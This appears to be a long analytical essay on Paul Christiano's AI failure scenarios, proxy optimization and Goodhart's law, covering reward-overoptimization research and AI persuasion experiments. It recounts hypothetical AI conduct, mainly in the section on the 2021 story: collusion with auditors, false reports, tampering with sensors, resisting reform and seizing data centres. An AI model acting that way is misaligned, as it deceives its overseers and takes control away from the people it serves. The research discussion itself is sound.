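
One objection to the scenario is that people try a new method on everything, soon notice where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. On this view, computers made calculation enormously easier without making anyone forget about love, honour or justice. The objection draws on the example of George Dantzig, the American mathematician who invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar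 from the list of foods, the next answer called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and chose a sensible diet himself.

Defenders of the scenario had two replies. The first was that Part I applies only when AI runs most of the economy (more than 90 per cent, according to one defender), which has no historical precedent. The second was that Dantzig's algorithm only made recommendations, so he could see the vinegar in the diet before anyone drank it, whereas a system that acts by itself may do harm before anyone checks.

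Dantzig's story is good evidence that people catch absurd errors, but poor evidence that they catch plausible ones. He could reject 500 gallons of vinegar without a theory of nutrition. If the computer had produced a pleasant menu that lacked a nutrient nobody had yet thought to measure, he might have eaten it for years.

The critique also found no particular sign of Part I unfolding, even though machine learning was in wide use by the end of the 2010s. One answer was that AI still had a very small effect on the economy. Another pointed to social media. The computer scientist Stuart Russell claims that systems built to maximise clicks have made users' politics more extreme, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. If he were right, one of the first large uses of the technology would already fit the pattern. But his claim is about causes, and many other things can make politics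 more extreme.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint in the comments on *What failure looks like*, asking whether Christiano was simply describing current events. He thought society had already lost most of its ability to pursue anything it could not measure in the short term. The two readers could disagree about whether the scenario was already visible because Christiano never specified how much distortion would count as the beginning of his failure. Without that threshold, Part I is hard to test against experience, although researchers can test parts of it, such as the claim about persuasion, in experiments.

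The last objection was that Christiano had no special reason to single out measurability, since a pessimist could also write frightening stories about other limitations of deep learning, the method behind most recent AI. For example, deep learning works better with large amounts of data. A country has at most a few hundred figures for its yearly or quarterly output, so deep learning might advance the study of individual markets much faster than the study of whole economies. It was also weak at working out causes.

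One reply was that deep learning would probably overcome the other limitations in time, while the gap between what people mean and what they measure seemed most likely to remain. This gap is also harder to notice from outside. An owner will notice the bad predictions of a system with too little data and stop relying on it, but a system with a bad measure produces excellent results by that measure, so its owner gives it more to do.

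### Hanson's appeal to research on agents

Economists have long studied what happens when one person, the principal, pays another, the agent, to act for them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that Christiano's fear did not fit this research. Hanson had spent years disputing an earlier scenario, in which a single AI system suddenly takes over the world.

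An agent who knows or does things that the principal cannot see can earn more than he would elsewhere. Economists call the extra pay an agency rent. Suppose a landowner hires a manager who could earn $50,000 elsewhere. She cannot watch him all day, so she offers a bonus for good harvests that brings his expected pay to $60,000. The additional $10,000 is his agency rent. If the estate doubled, Hanson would expect the rent to roughly double, but the owner's income would double too, and she would still be better off for having hired him.

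Hanson read Christiano's scenario as requiring rents and losses to grow so much faster than the benefits that people would end up far worse off than without AI, and he knew of no support for this. Economists had found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination among agents, but they had not found that smarter agents are worse, all else equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents.

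Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help running a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do better with stupider advisers. He did not claim to have proved Christiano wrong, but he thought people who consider AI radically different from other agents should have to justify that view.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, put Hanson's interpretation to Christiano, who rejected it. He did not expect AI systems to earn unusual rents, but thought ordinary rents would make them collectively rich and a powerful competitor to people. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. He thought AI would probably still increase people's wealth, but that people also care about their "fraction of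 influence over the future".

If people start with all of an economy worth 100 and later control 500 of an economy worth 10,000, they are five times richer but their share has fallen to 5 per cent. The landowner does not worry that her manager will shrink her share in this way, because he is one man with a salary. She would have reason to worry if every manager in the country saved his rents and they eventually owned most of the land.

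This answers Hanson's main point, but it also makes Part I milder than it first appears. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable, since Christiano had written that proxies would stop matching the goals they stand for and that people would be getting richer only "for a while". They also passed on the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection that people have used more proxies and optimized them harder since the industrial revolution, yet life has kept getting better. That record does not exclude a later turning point, but anyone who predicts one needs to explain why it has not happened already.

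Carlier and Davidson also concluded that economists' models provide little evidence on the matter either way. They searched extensively for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and found only two papers. In nearly all the models, the principal knows every action the agent might take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which the principal rewards a result without realising that the agent can achieve it by disastrous means. He thought economists paid this case little attention because the conclusion follows immediately. Most models also assume that a court will enforce the contract.

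Courts matter for Hanson's royal child as well. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle and protector took the throne as Richard III, and the boy soon disappeared. Having a more capable protector did not help Edward, because no institution could hold Richard to his duty. The case shows that Hanson's modest losses depend on someone being able to punish the agent. It does not show that clever advisers are generally dangerous, since adult kings lost their thrones too.

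Hanson was unimpressed by complaints about the models' assumptions, which he said people could make against any theory in any field. He had a point, since Carlier and Davidson's criticisms give no positive reason to expect disaster. They themselves thought new models could show how much AI agents could earn for themselves. Outside this dispute, *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the same economic theory and the law of agency to AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little human involvement.

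### Why people might not be able to undo it

Even a badly run society can change course if people still have the power to do so. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Clarke (2020) thought Christiano had not made clear why people would lose that power, and proposed five mechanisms by which this could happen.

The first is competition. A police chief may realise that his crime-prediction software is biased against people of colour, but dropping it could raise the reported crime rate and damage his career. Powerful people who profit from the systems will also lobby against restrictions. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019. Real uncertainty adds to the delay, because most of the clear numbers will be improving while critics can offer only a vague sense that life could be better. Dependency also makes the systems harder to give up.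 If AI systems do most of the work of doctors and lawyers, a country will close most of its medical and law schools, and eventually few people will be able to take the work back.

Finally, the systems may resist reform. Clarke imagines an automated police service that tries to minimise complaints by the end of each day. Even without long-term plans, it might better protect people who don't complain. A more general system could cut funding for research into better AI or divide the people who want reform.

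Winner would have recognised everything in the 2019 scenario except the machines' resistance. The Skolt herders faced the same kind of competition and became as dependent on their snowmobiles as the scenario's society is on its machines. Shah thought that dependency and resistance were the main reasons to expect a permanent failure.

Clarke used New Zealand as a historical precedent. British traders sold guns and metal tools to the Māori for land. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because trade at first made the Māori richer and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed. About 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the settlers were strong enough, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars, and by 1872 they controlled much of the country's future. Shah found the comparison surprisingly good.

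The comparison fits the early stages best. Trade created a dependence that nobody intended, as Part I describes. But the settlers had their own plans for the land, whereas the systems in Part I have no aim beyond their measures. The later confiscations look more like the influence-seeking of Part II. Christiano came to a similar view of his own scenario. In a remark that a reader later posted under *What failure looks like*, he says that the problem becomes permanent mainly through misaligned systems that seek power. If so, Part I without Part II might be a long and damaging mistake that people could still correct.

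Clarke's other precedents were climate change and the adoption of farming. He considered all three far from decisive, and suggested looking for cases in which the same mechanisms had failed to make a problem permanent. Leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer are two such cases. They show that the first four mechanisms can delay a remedy for decades without preventing it, at least where people can measure the harm and find a substitute.

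It is also unclear how bad a permanent failure would be. Clarke considered outcomes ranging from slow extinction to a world better than the present one, in which people lead good lives but have less influence over the future than they could have had. He compared two existing systems that reward measured performance. Academic careers depend on publications, which distorts research, but academics still produce much important work. CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime, led to widespread misreporting. According to Clarke, reported crime in New York was down 80 per cent in one year, while police officers put the true fall at about 40 per cent. His source was a podcast, so the numbers are uncertain. If they are right, crime fell substantially even though half of the reported improvement was false.

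Interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that the risk of failed alignment makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. This rough estimate allows for the chance that people succeed, and it covers alignment failure in general, not just Part I. If people failed as badly as possible, he thought the loss would be close to 100 per cent.

### What changed in the 2021 story

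Two years after the essay, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) described in much more detail how people might keep repairing their measures and still lose control. "Outer" alignment means that engineers train a system to pursue a goal that matches what people want.

The story begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories, choose investments and design weapons. People soon understand so little of this work that they judge it only by its results. In one early scandal, an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory's system colludes with the auditors to report revenue that does not exist. In a third, automated drones in a war game let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it look reassuring.

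People fix all these problems. They penalise a system when anyone later discovers a fraud, replace false accounts with corrected ones, and check the city by satellite. They audit the auditors and install hundreds of cameras, so that nobody can fool them by corrupting a single camera. These repairs go well beyond those in the 2019 essay, and for a long time they work. People become healthier, better educated and happier by every measure they have.

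But the machines also build and maintain the cameras, accounts and rules, and people gradually stop understanding those as well. For a time, "watchdogs" can explain why some development is dangerous, and people act on their warnings. Later, nobody can distinguish a real warning from a false one. A sceptical AI auditor always reports a problem that it cannot demonstrate in terms people understand, and a less sceptical one always reports that everything is fine. Lindblom had relied on watchdogs to defend neglected interests, but they could do so only while other people understood their warnings.

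The scenario ends suddenly, when machines disable or take over the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The measured results are better than ever, even though people are dead or powerless.

Shulman had raised this possibility in 2019, when he asked why a system rewarded for good-looking videos would not tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that weaker AI systems would probably detect early signs of tampering, so even in a failure scenario it would happen quite late. In the 2021 story, tampering still happens late, but it is now the climax. The story also makes his 2020 answer about shares of influence much less reassuring, because people no longer end up as rich minority owners of the future.

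Some readers wondered why none of the inspecting AIs would expose the plan to earn a reward. Christiano replied that people would have to be unable to recognise the plan as bad even after hearing all its flaws, perhaps because it involved machines too complicated for them to follow. He considered this one of the more pessimistic parts of the story. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he added that the work of understanding a field well enough to use AI in it is itself likely to be automated, and an audience member immediately objected.

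Christiano assumed for the story that alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he did not present it as his forecast. The events take about three years, which he thought a little fast. He considered the danger much smaller if change were much slower, because people would have time to solve the problems. He also doubted that society would be as united as the story implies. In another kind of failure he considered likely, society breaks down much earlier, with people yelling at each other while AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft.

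## Whether optimization adds something that drift lacks

Unlike the Skolts who bought snowmobiles, the machines in Christiano's 2021 story were pursuing scores. A hypothetical example with invented numbers makes the difference between proxy optimization and drift easier to see.

### Side effects that partly cancel

Suppose a society adopts 100 innovations, each for its own narrow purpose and each with one side effect on welfare. The side effects are independent, with an average of 0 points and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1 point. Good and bad effects partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of 10 points, the square root of 100. About two in three such societies end up within 10 points of where they started, and about one in twenty moves by more than 20. The expected change is zero, so nobody could say in advance whether a given society will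 gain or lose.

Winner's technologies interact, so it is too strong to assume that their side effects are independent. If every pair of side effects has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total rises to about 33, roughly three times its value under independence, but the total still has no expected direction.

### Choosing by an imperfect score

Suppose an agency scores many options and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the option's true value plus an error. Value and error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 100 options, the winner scores about 3.5 on average. Value and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that score on average, and the winner's true value is about 1.8. With 10,000 options, the winner scores about 5.4 on average and has a true value of about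 2.7.

The agency will be disappointed either way, since the top-scoring option is worth only half its score, and the shortfall grows as the search widens. But the agency still gets a better option by searching harder, so a measure can lead people to overestimate their success and still improve their choices.

### Taking from what nobody measures

Search has a different effect when raising the score takes resources from something else. Suppose a school divides 10 units of teaching time between drills in vocabulary, which a test measures, and writing, which it does not. If the school spends x units on drills and y on writing, let the students' welfare be √x + √y, so that each extra unit of either helps less than the one before.

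| Measured x | Unmeasured y | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If a school starts with two units of drills and adds more to raise its test score, its students benefit until it reaches five units. The sixth unit lowers their welfare by only about 0.02, which hardly anyone would notice, while the tenth lowers it by 0.84. The test score rises with every unit, so a school chasing the score has no reason to stop.

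Harder search therefore does harm when it comes at the expense of what the measure omits, as in the school. It can also do harm by exploiting the measure's errors. The agency avoided this second harm because the errors in its measure were modest and unrelated to true value, so a high score was still good evidence of a good option.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted such failures into four kinds in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates one kind, regressional failure, with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The team will probably improve because height helps, but it will also draft some tall people who play badly. The agency with the noisy scores has the same problem, and it can correct its expectations by halving every score.

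In extremal failure, the search reaches unfamiliar cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a system that learns from ordinary cases that longer answers are better, then produces answers so long that the extra length adds nothing. *Embedded Agency* treats this as scarier than regressional failure because the relationship can break down sharply and with little warning.

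Causal failure happens when a measure correlates with the goal but raising the measure does not advance the goal. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Adversarial failure happens when somebody manipulates the measure on purpose, as the police commander did by turning victims away. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises this as adversaries gaming the chosen proxy.

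### When an incomplete goal becomes costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a general form of the school's problem. In its model, a robot works for a person who cares about many attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The person gives the robot a goal that includes only some of these attributes.

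They proved that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible level. In the school, writing ends up with no time. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the goal. That would raise its score, so the optimization would not yet have settled.

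The loss may be limited. The students' welfare at x = 10 is 29 per cent below its peak, because writing time cannot fall below zero and drills still do some good. The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describes when welfare falls below any given level. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or very bad, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough to cause that much damage. Welfare with diminishing returns to each attribute can meet the first condition, but a guaranteed minimum for every missing attribute rules out the second. If the law required three units of writing, the school could not push welfare below 4.38, although an inspector would need a way to check the writing, which the test does not measure.

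Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two remedies within their model. If the robot leaves every missing attribute exactly as it was, any rise in a suitable score is a real gain. They conceded that this is hard to do with a large and unknown set of attributes. Alternatively, people can keep updating the goal so that it always includes whatever matters most to them then. Each update then brings an improvement, provided the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world too quickly for people to react.

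### How much pressure a learned measure can bear

These theorems show what can happen, but not how soon. Gao and colleagues measured how soon it happens with a reward model, which is used in training a chat assistant and predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Engineers use the model's score as a proxy for human judgement and optimize the assistant's answers to raise that score.

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained much smaller proxy reward models on its choices. They then optimized the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

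They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the optimized answers have moved from the assistant's original ones. The gain in gold reward, R, followed these curves:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α stands for the benefit of optimization and β for the damage that builds up as it continues. For best-of-n sampling, gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain reaches 1 at d = 2 and returns to 0 at d = 4. For reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

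Gao and colleagues based the best-of-n formula on data from up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on 60,000. This increased d only from about 2.4 to 3.2, because d grows very slowly with n. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they could withstand more optimization. Assistants with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes tested, reached their peaks at almost the same distance, so the larger one did not exploit the proxy sooner.

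The fall after the peak needs an explanation, because bell-shaped errors unrelated to value would have let gold reward keep rising, as they did for the agency. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to extremal failure. They thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial failure and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate the proxy.

Later work has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train an assistant directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. With M comparisons and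 a KL divergence of at most K, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

More optimization can bring more gain only while K is below log M; beyond that, further gain requires more comparisons. For best-of-n sampling, the number of answers worth searching therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. By the formula alone, however, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by only about 40 per cent.

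Aouad and colleagues tested their formula across that range, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. The formula accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak reward. A plain logarithm of M did almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the experiments support slow growth more firmly than the exact square root. The theory also puts an upper limit on the gain, but it does not imply that true reward must fall after reaching that limit.

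Both experiments treated the gold reward as correct by definition, which limits how well they apply to the whimper scenario. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that real judges may choose an answer that only appears to match what they want, and their curves leave this error out. Christiano's investors, surrounded by flattering advisers, make this error.

### Rare, enormous errors

The agency's errors followed a bell curve, so they were almost never huge. Suppose instead that one score in every 1,000 also contains a slip that adds between 100 and 1,000 points. A search through 100 options usually includes no slip, and the winner's true value averages about 1.6. Among 10,000 options there will be about ten slips, and the option with the largest one will win. Its true value averages about zero, the same as for an option picked at random, so the larger search loses the entire benefit of the smaller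 one.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. Heavy-tailed errors take extreme values much more often than a bell curve allows. If such errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, choosing options with ever higher scores eventually brings true value back to its average. If the errors instead have a sufficiently light tail and true value has no upper limit, true value keeps rising.

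Engineers commonly penalise KL divergence to keep an assistant close to its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues showed that this may give no protection against heavy-tailed errors in the reward. An assistant could behave almost exactly as before but very occasionally produce an answer that is mistakenly given an enormous score. Its average reward would be huge, but its usefulness would hardly change.

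Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. This makes extreme scoring errors less of a worry, but it also makes the fall that Gao and colleagues observed harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the errors were related to true value. In their example, only middling options, with a true value between −1 and 1, have any error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from those options, so selecting for high scores misses the excellent ones even though the errors are light-tailed.

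El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, where excessive optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful, and found that which form holds depends on the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that error and value are independent. When both follow a bell curve and value varies more than error, they found a benign form, in which the score becomes nearly useless for ranking the top options against one another, but those options keep getting better. In another case, where errors were heavy-tailed and the largest tended to occur where value was lowest, optimization drove true value to its minimum.

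A proxy can therefore stay harmless under heavy optimization, but whether it does depends on its extreme errors, which people have seldom seen when they choose it. Good results from a search through 100 options are weak evidence of how the same score will perform with 10,000.

### Drift as a weak search

Winner's account does not quite fit the picture of random side effects. He complains on page 327 that people adopt a means as soon as someone shows it has "a narrow utility", whatever its wider implications. Narrow utility is a proxy for value to society, so drift already involves some selection, though the standard is so low that nearly anything useful passes. Winner adds that this approach was fruitful from perhaps the early seventeenth century to the early twentieth. His history resembles the school's, in which chasing the score helped for a while before it did harm.

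Whether this selection gives drift a direction depends on how usefulness relates to side effects. Suppose that both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a society adopts 100 innovations, taking any whose usefulness is above zero. If usefulness and side effects are unrelated, the expected total side effect is zero. If they have a correlation of −0.3, so that more useful innovations tend to have worse side effects, the expected total is about −24. With the same correlation, if the society instead chooses each of the 100 innovations as the most useful of 100 candidates, the expected total falls to about −75.

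The correlation will probably be negative where people make something useful by passing its costs on to others. When a factory saves money by dumping its mercury into the brook, the same act produces both the saving and the harm. Heilbroner's societies, which tried to minimise costs, would have found many such savings. There is less reason to expect a correlation when the harm comes from uses nobody had thought of, as with Farnsworth's television tube.

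Side effects can also tend in a bad direction without making the society worse off overall. In the example, the adopted innovations bring about 80 points of usefulness under the low standard and about 250 under the harder search. If side effects count equally with usefulness, the society gains 56 points under the low standard and about 175 under the harder search. The harder search makes it worse off only if each point of side effects counts more than about three times as much as a point of usefulness. This is one way to understand Garfinkel's observation that life has improved while people optimized proxies harder. Winner chose cases that had gone wrong, so his examples cannot settle how large the side effects are or how closely they follow usefulness.

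The example also assumes that people go on wanting the same things, but in reverse adaptation their wants change. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related mistake by a machine. A person might take a better-paid job to buy a house near her parents, and a system that learns goals from her choices might infer that she wants money for its own sake. In one case constructed in the paper, even slight confusion between means and ends leads to severe misalignment. Winner's reversal happens gradually as people adjust to their equipment, whereas a machine could start pursuing the means while people still wanted the original end.

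### An old pressure, a faster one or a new one

Drift and proxy optimization thus differ in degree, with proxy optimization involving a stronger search. Markets and bureaucracies may already have supplied the pressure to optimize, AI may add only speed and reach, or it may add a new kind of pressure. The second possibility has the best support, but greater speed and reach can still change a great deal.

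There is a strong case that the aim behind the pressure is old, as Christiano acknowledged in *What failure looks like*. Firms pursued profit and agencies pursued their own survival long before machine learning. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a badly specified reward to an incomplete contract. Contracts are usually incomplete because a complete one would be impossible or too expensive to write, and engineers face similar limits when they try to specify everything an AI system should take into account.

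But firms and agencies had to rely on people to carry out their searches. A department that wanted to discourage complaints needed clerks who would turn victims away, and some might have refused or told a newspaper. Courts and customs also filled gaps in contracts. People took into account some of what the measure omitted, even when nobody rewarded them for it. This made the search slower and less thorough, which is a large part of why societies could tolerate bad proxies.

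Faster search alone might make fairly little difference. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10,000 options is about one and a half times as far above average as the best of 100. If side effects follow the same pattern, the wider search would increase both harms and benefits by about half. AI would then make familiar problems worse without changing their character, much as Hanson expected agents' rents to grow along with the economy.

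Speed matters much more when people need time to correct a mistake. Suppose an inspector visits the school once a year and can restore the even split between drills and writing. If the school moves one unit towards drills each year, welfare has fallen by only 0.02 when she arrives. If it moves all five units in one year, welfare has fallen by 1.31. The goal, the measure and the inspector are the same in both cases. This is why Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell needed to limit the robot's speed to guarantee that regular updates would help.

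A wider search is more likely to find a rare error in the measure it uses. A manager who compares 100 plans may never come across an error in her scoring system that a machine comparing 10,000 would almost certainly find. A large enough difference in degree can therefore make a helpful measure useless, without any new aim or intention to cheat.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the best formal case that capable optimization differs in kind from drift. It compares a system that pursues a fixed goal judged only by outcomes, such as curing a disease by whatever means work, with a system that acts without any information about the world or what people want. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will fall over, while a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, with disastrous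 results for people.

Under the model's conditions, random behaviour is safe and highly capable pursuit of almost any fixed proxy is catastrophic. The designer could avoid this by describing human preferences in enough detail, but that would require an impractical amount of information. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results, so in this model too, more optimization stops helping after some point.

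The theorem requires that nearly all possible outcomes be much worse than the present, and that the goal stay fixed while the system acts on an excellent understanding of its surroundings. It therefore doesn't cover an institution that revises its goals in time. Marklund and colleagues also note that most known cases in which AI systems exploited a flawed objective were benign.

Random behaviour is also a poor model of drift, because Winner's innovators were competent people whose machines worked. Competent people can do great damage as a side effect of their work, as the makers of chlorofluorocarbons did.

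Adversarial failure is a better candidate for something that drift lacks. Drift cannot deceive anyone, because it has no target and no checks to pass. A police commander can deceive his superiors, but he needs the cooperation of people who understand what he is doing, and an experienced inspector knows most of the tricks. If a machine could work out how its inspectors judge success and satisfy them in ways no person had thought of, it would not need familiar tricks or anyone's cooperation, so there would be nobody to question about what the measure had left out.

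## What AI systems do when trained on measurable goals

People game measures even without AI, so evidence about AI needs a human baseline. The English health service is a good one because in the early 2000s the government attached strong rewards and penalties to a small set of numbers.

### Targets in English hospitals

From 2001 to 2005, every NHS trust (a local body that runs hospitals or ambulances) received an annual rating of zero to three stars. Gwyn Bevan, a professor of management science, and Christopher Hood, a professor of government, describe the ratings as a process of naming and shaming in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). In a longer article, *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), they compared the system to Soviet planning and said it combined targets with "an element of terror". In their view, the system rested on the assumptions that a measured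 part could stand for the whole and that measurement problems and gaming did not matter.

The targets did improve the results being measured. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent by the spring of 2004, when a four-hour target was in force. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by the London School of Economics, had "no doubt" that the approach worked and said waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". The economist Carol Propper and her colleagues compared England with Scotland, which did not penalise missed targets. They concluded that the targets had shortened waits for planned operations and found no clear sign that other care had suffered.

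Some of the improvement was false or harmed other patients. Hospitals kept people waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours started only when a patient came through the door. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The hospital made the same trade as the school that takes hours from writing for vocabulary drills, but with much worse consequences.

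In *Gaming in targetworld*, Hood (2006) used documents and interviews with senior officials to look for three classic ways in which Soviet managers had gamed their targets: holding back one year to keep the next year's target low, letting good performance slip to the required level, and meeting the letter of a target while defeating its purpose. He found signs of all three in Britain.

The health service therefore resembles Clarke's account of crime in New York, where some of the improvement was real and some was inflated. It also shows how people discover gaming, since nurses, paramedics and eye surgeons understood what was happening and could tell someone.

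### Training chatbots to persuade

Christiano's campaigner could quickly test whether a message moved Bob towards Alice, but not whether it helped him decide well. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities have since run the first kind of test on a large scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults exchange messages with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

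The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most persuasive was telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point.

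The team also optimized persuasion directly. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, they generated at least 12 draft replies and used the one with the highest predicted score, a method called best-of-n sampling that Gao and colleagues had also studied. This made a small open model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

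The researchers picked out 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and had a model with web search grade their accuracy. Its grades agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the share depended on how the models had become persuasive.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
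|---|---|---|
| Choosing each reply with the reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations | +0.3, within chance | +4.9 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with that of March 2025 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a large open model to use made-up information | −0.7, within chance | −2.5 |

The reward model's score did not include accuracy, and accuracy fell a little. The fall was much larger between the two versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained them, so nobody outside the company can say what caused it. The last row suggests that false claims are a by-product of making many claims, rather than persuasive in themselves. A model that makes 25 claims in a conversation will persuade more people than one that makes five, and it also tends to get more of its claims wrong. The researchers estimated that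 the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across all their conditions.

However, among models that had received identical chat training, the larger ones did better on both the measured goal, persuasion, and the unmeasured one, accuracy. The trade-off between the two appeared when people pushed specifically for persuasion.

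Accuracy is also only a rough stand-in for what Christiano had in mind. A voter can hear 40 true claims that all favour one side and be no closer to a good decision. Nobody in these experiments trained a model to help people judge well, so the experiments cannot show that this would have been harder than training one to persuade. They do confirm that training a model to persuade is easy, and that doing so can harm something the campaigner doesn't measure.

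### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Campaigns could always hire skilled persuaders, so AI adds pressure only if it persuades better than they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. The models were ordinary commercial ones, instructed to use the fact-heavy strategy that had worked best in the earlier experiments.

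| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | Lead of AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They included more facts in their messages, but their persuasiveness did not clearly improve.

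The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This suggests that the AI won through the volume of its writing rather than any special insight into people, which fits the view that AI mainly speeds up an old pressure.

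The volume of claims matters because listeners have no time to check them. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether the participant felt that the other side had lied. False claims were about as strongly associated with opinion change as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the systems. In Christiano's scenario, too, the people being persuaded cannot act as a check on the systems.

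In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Many people would endorse the goal measured here. Other researchers have used chatbots to talk people both out of conspiracy theories and into them, so the same skill can help or harm depending on who sets the goal.

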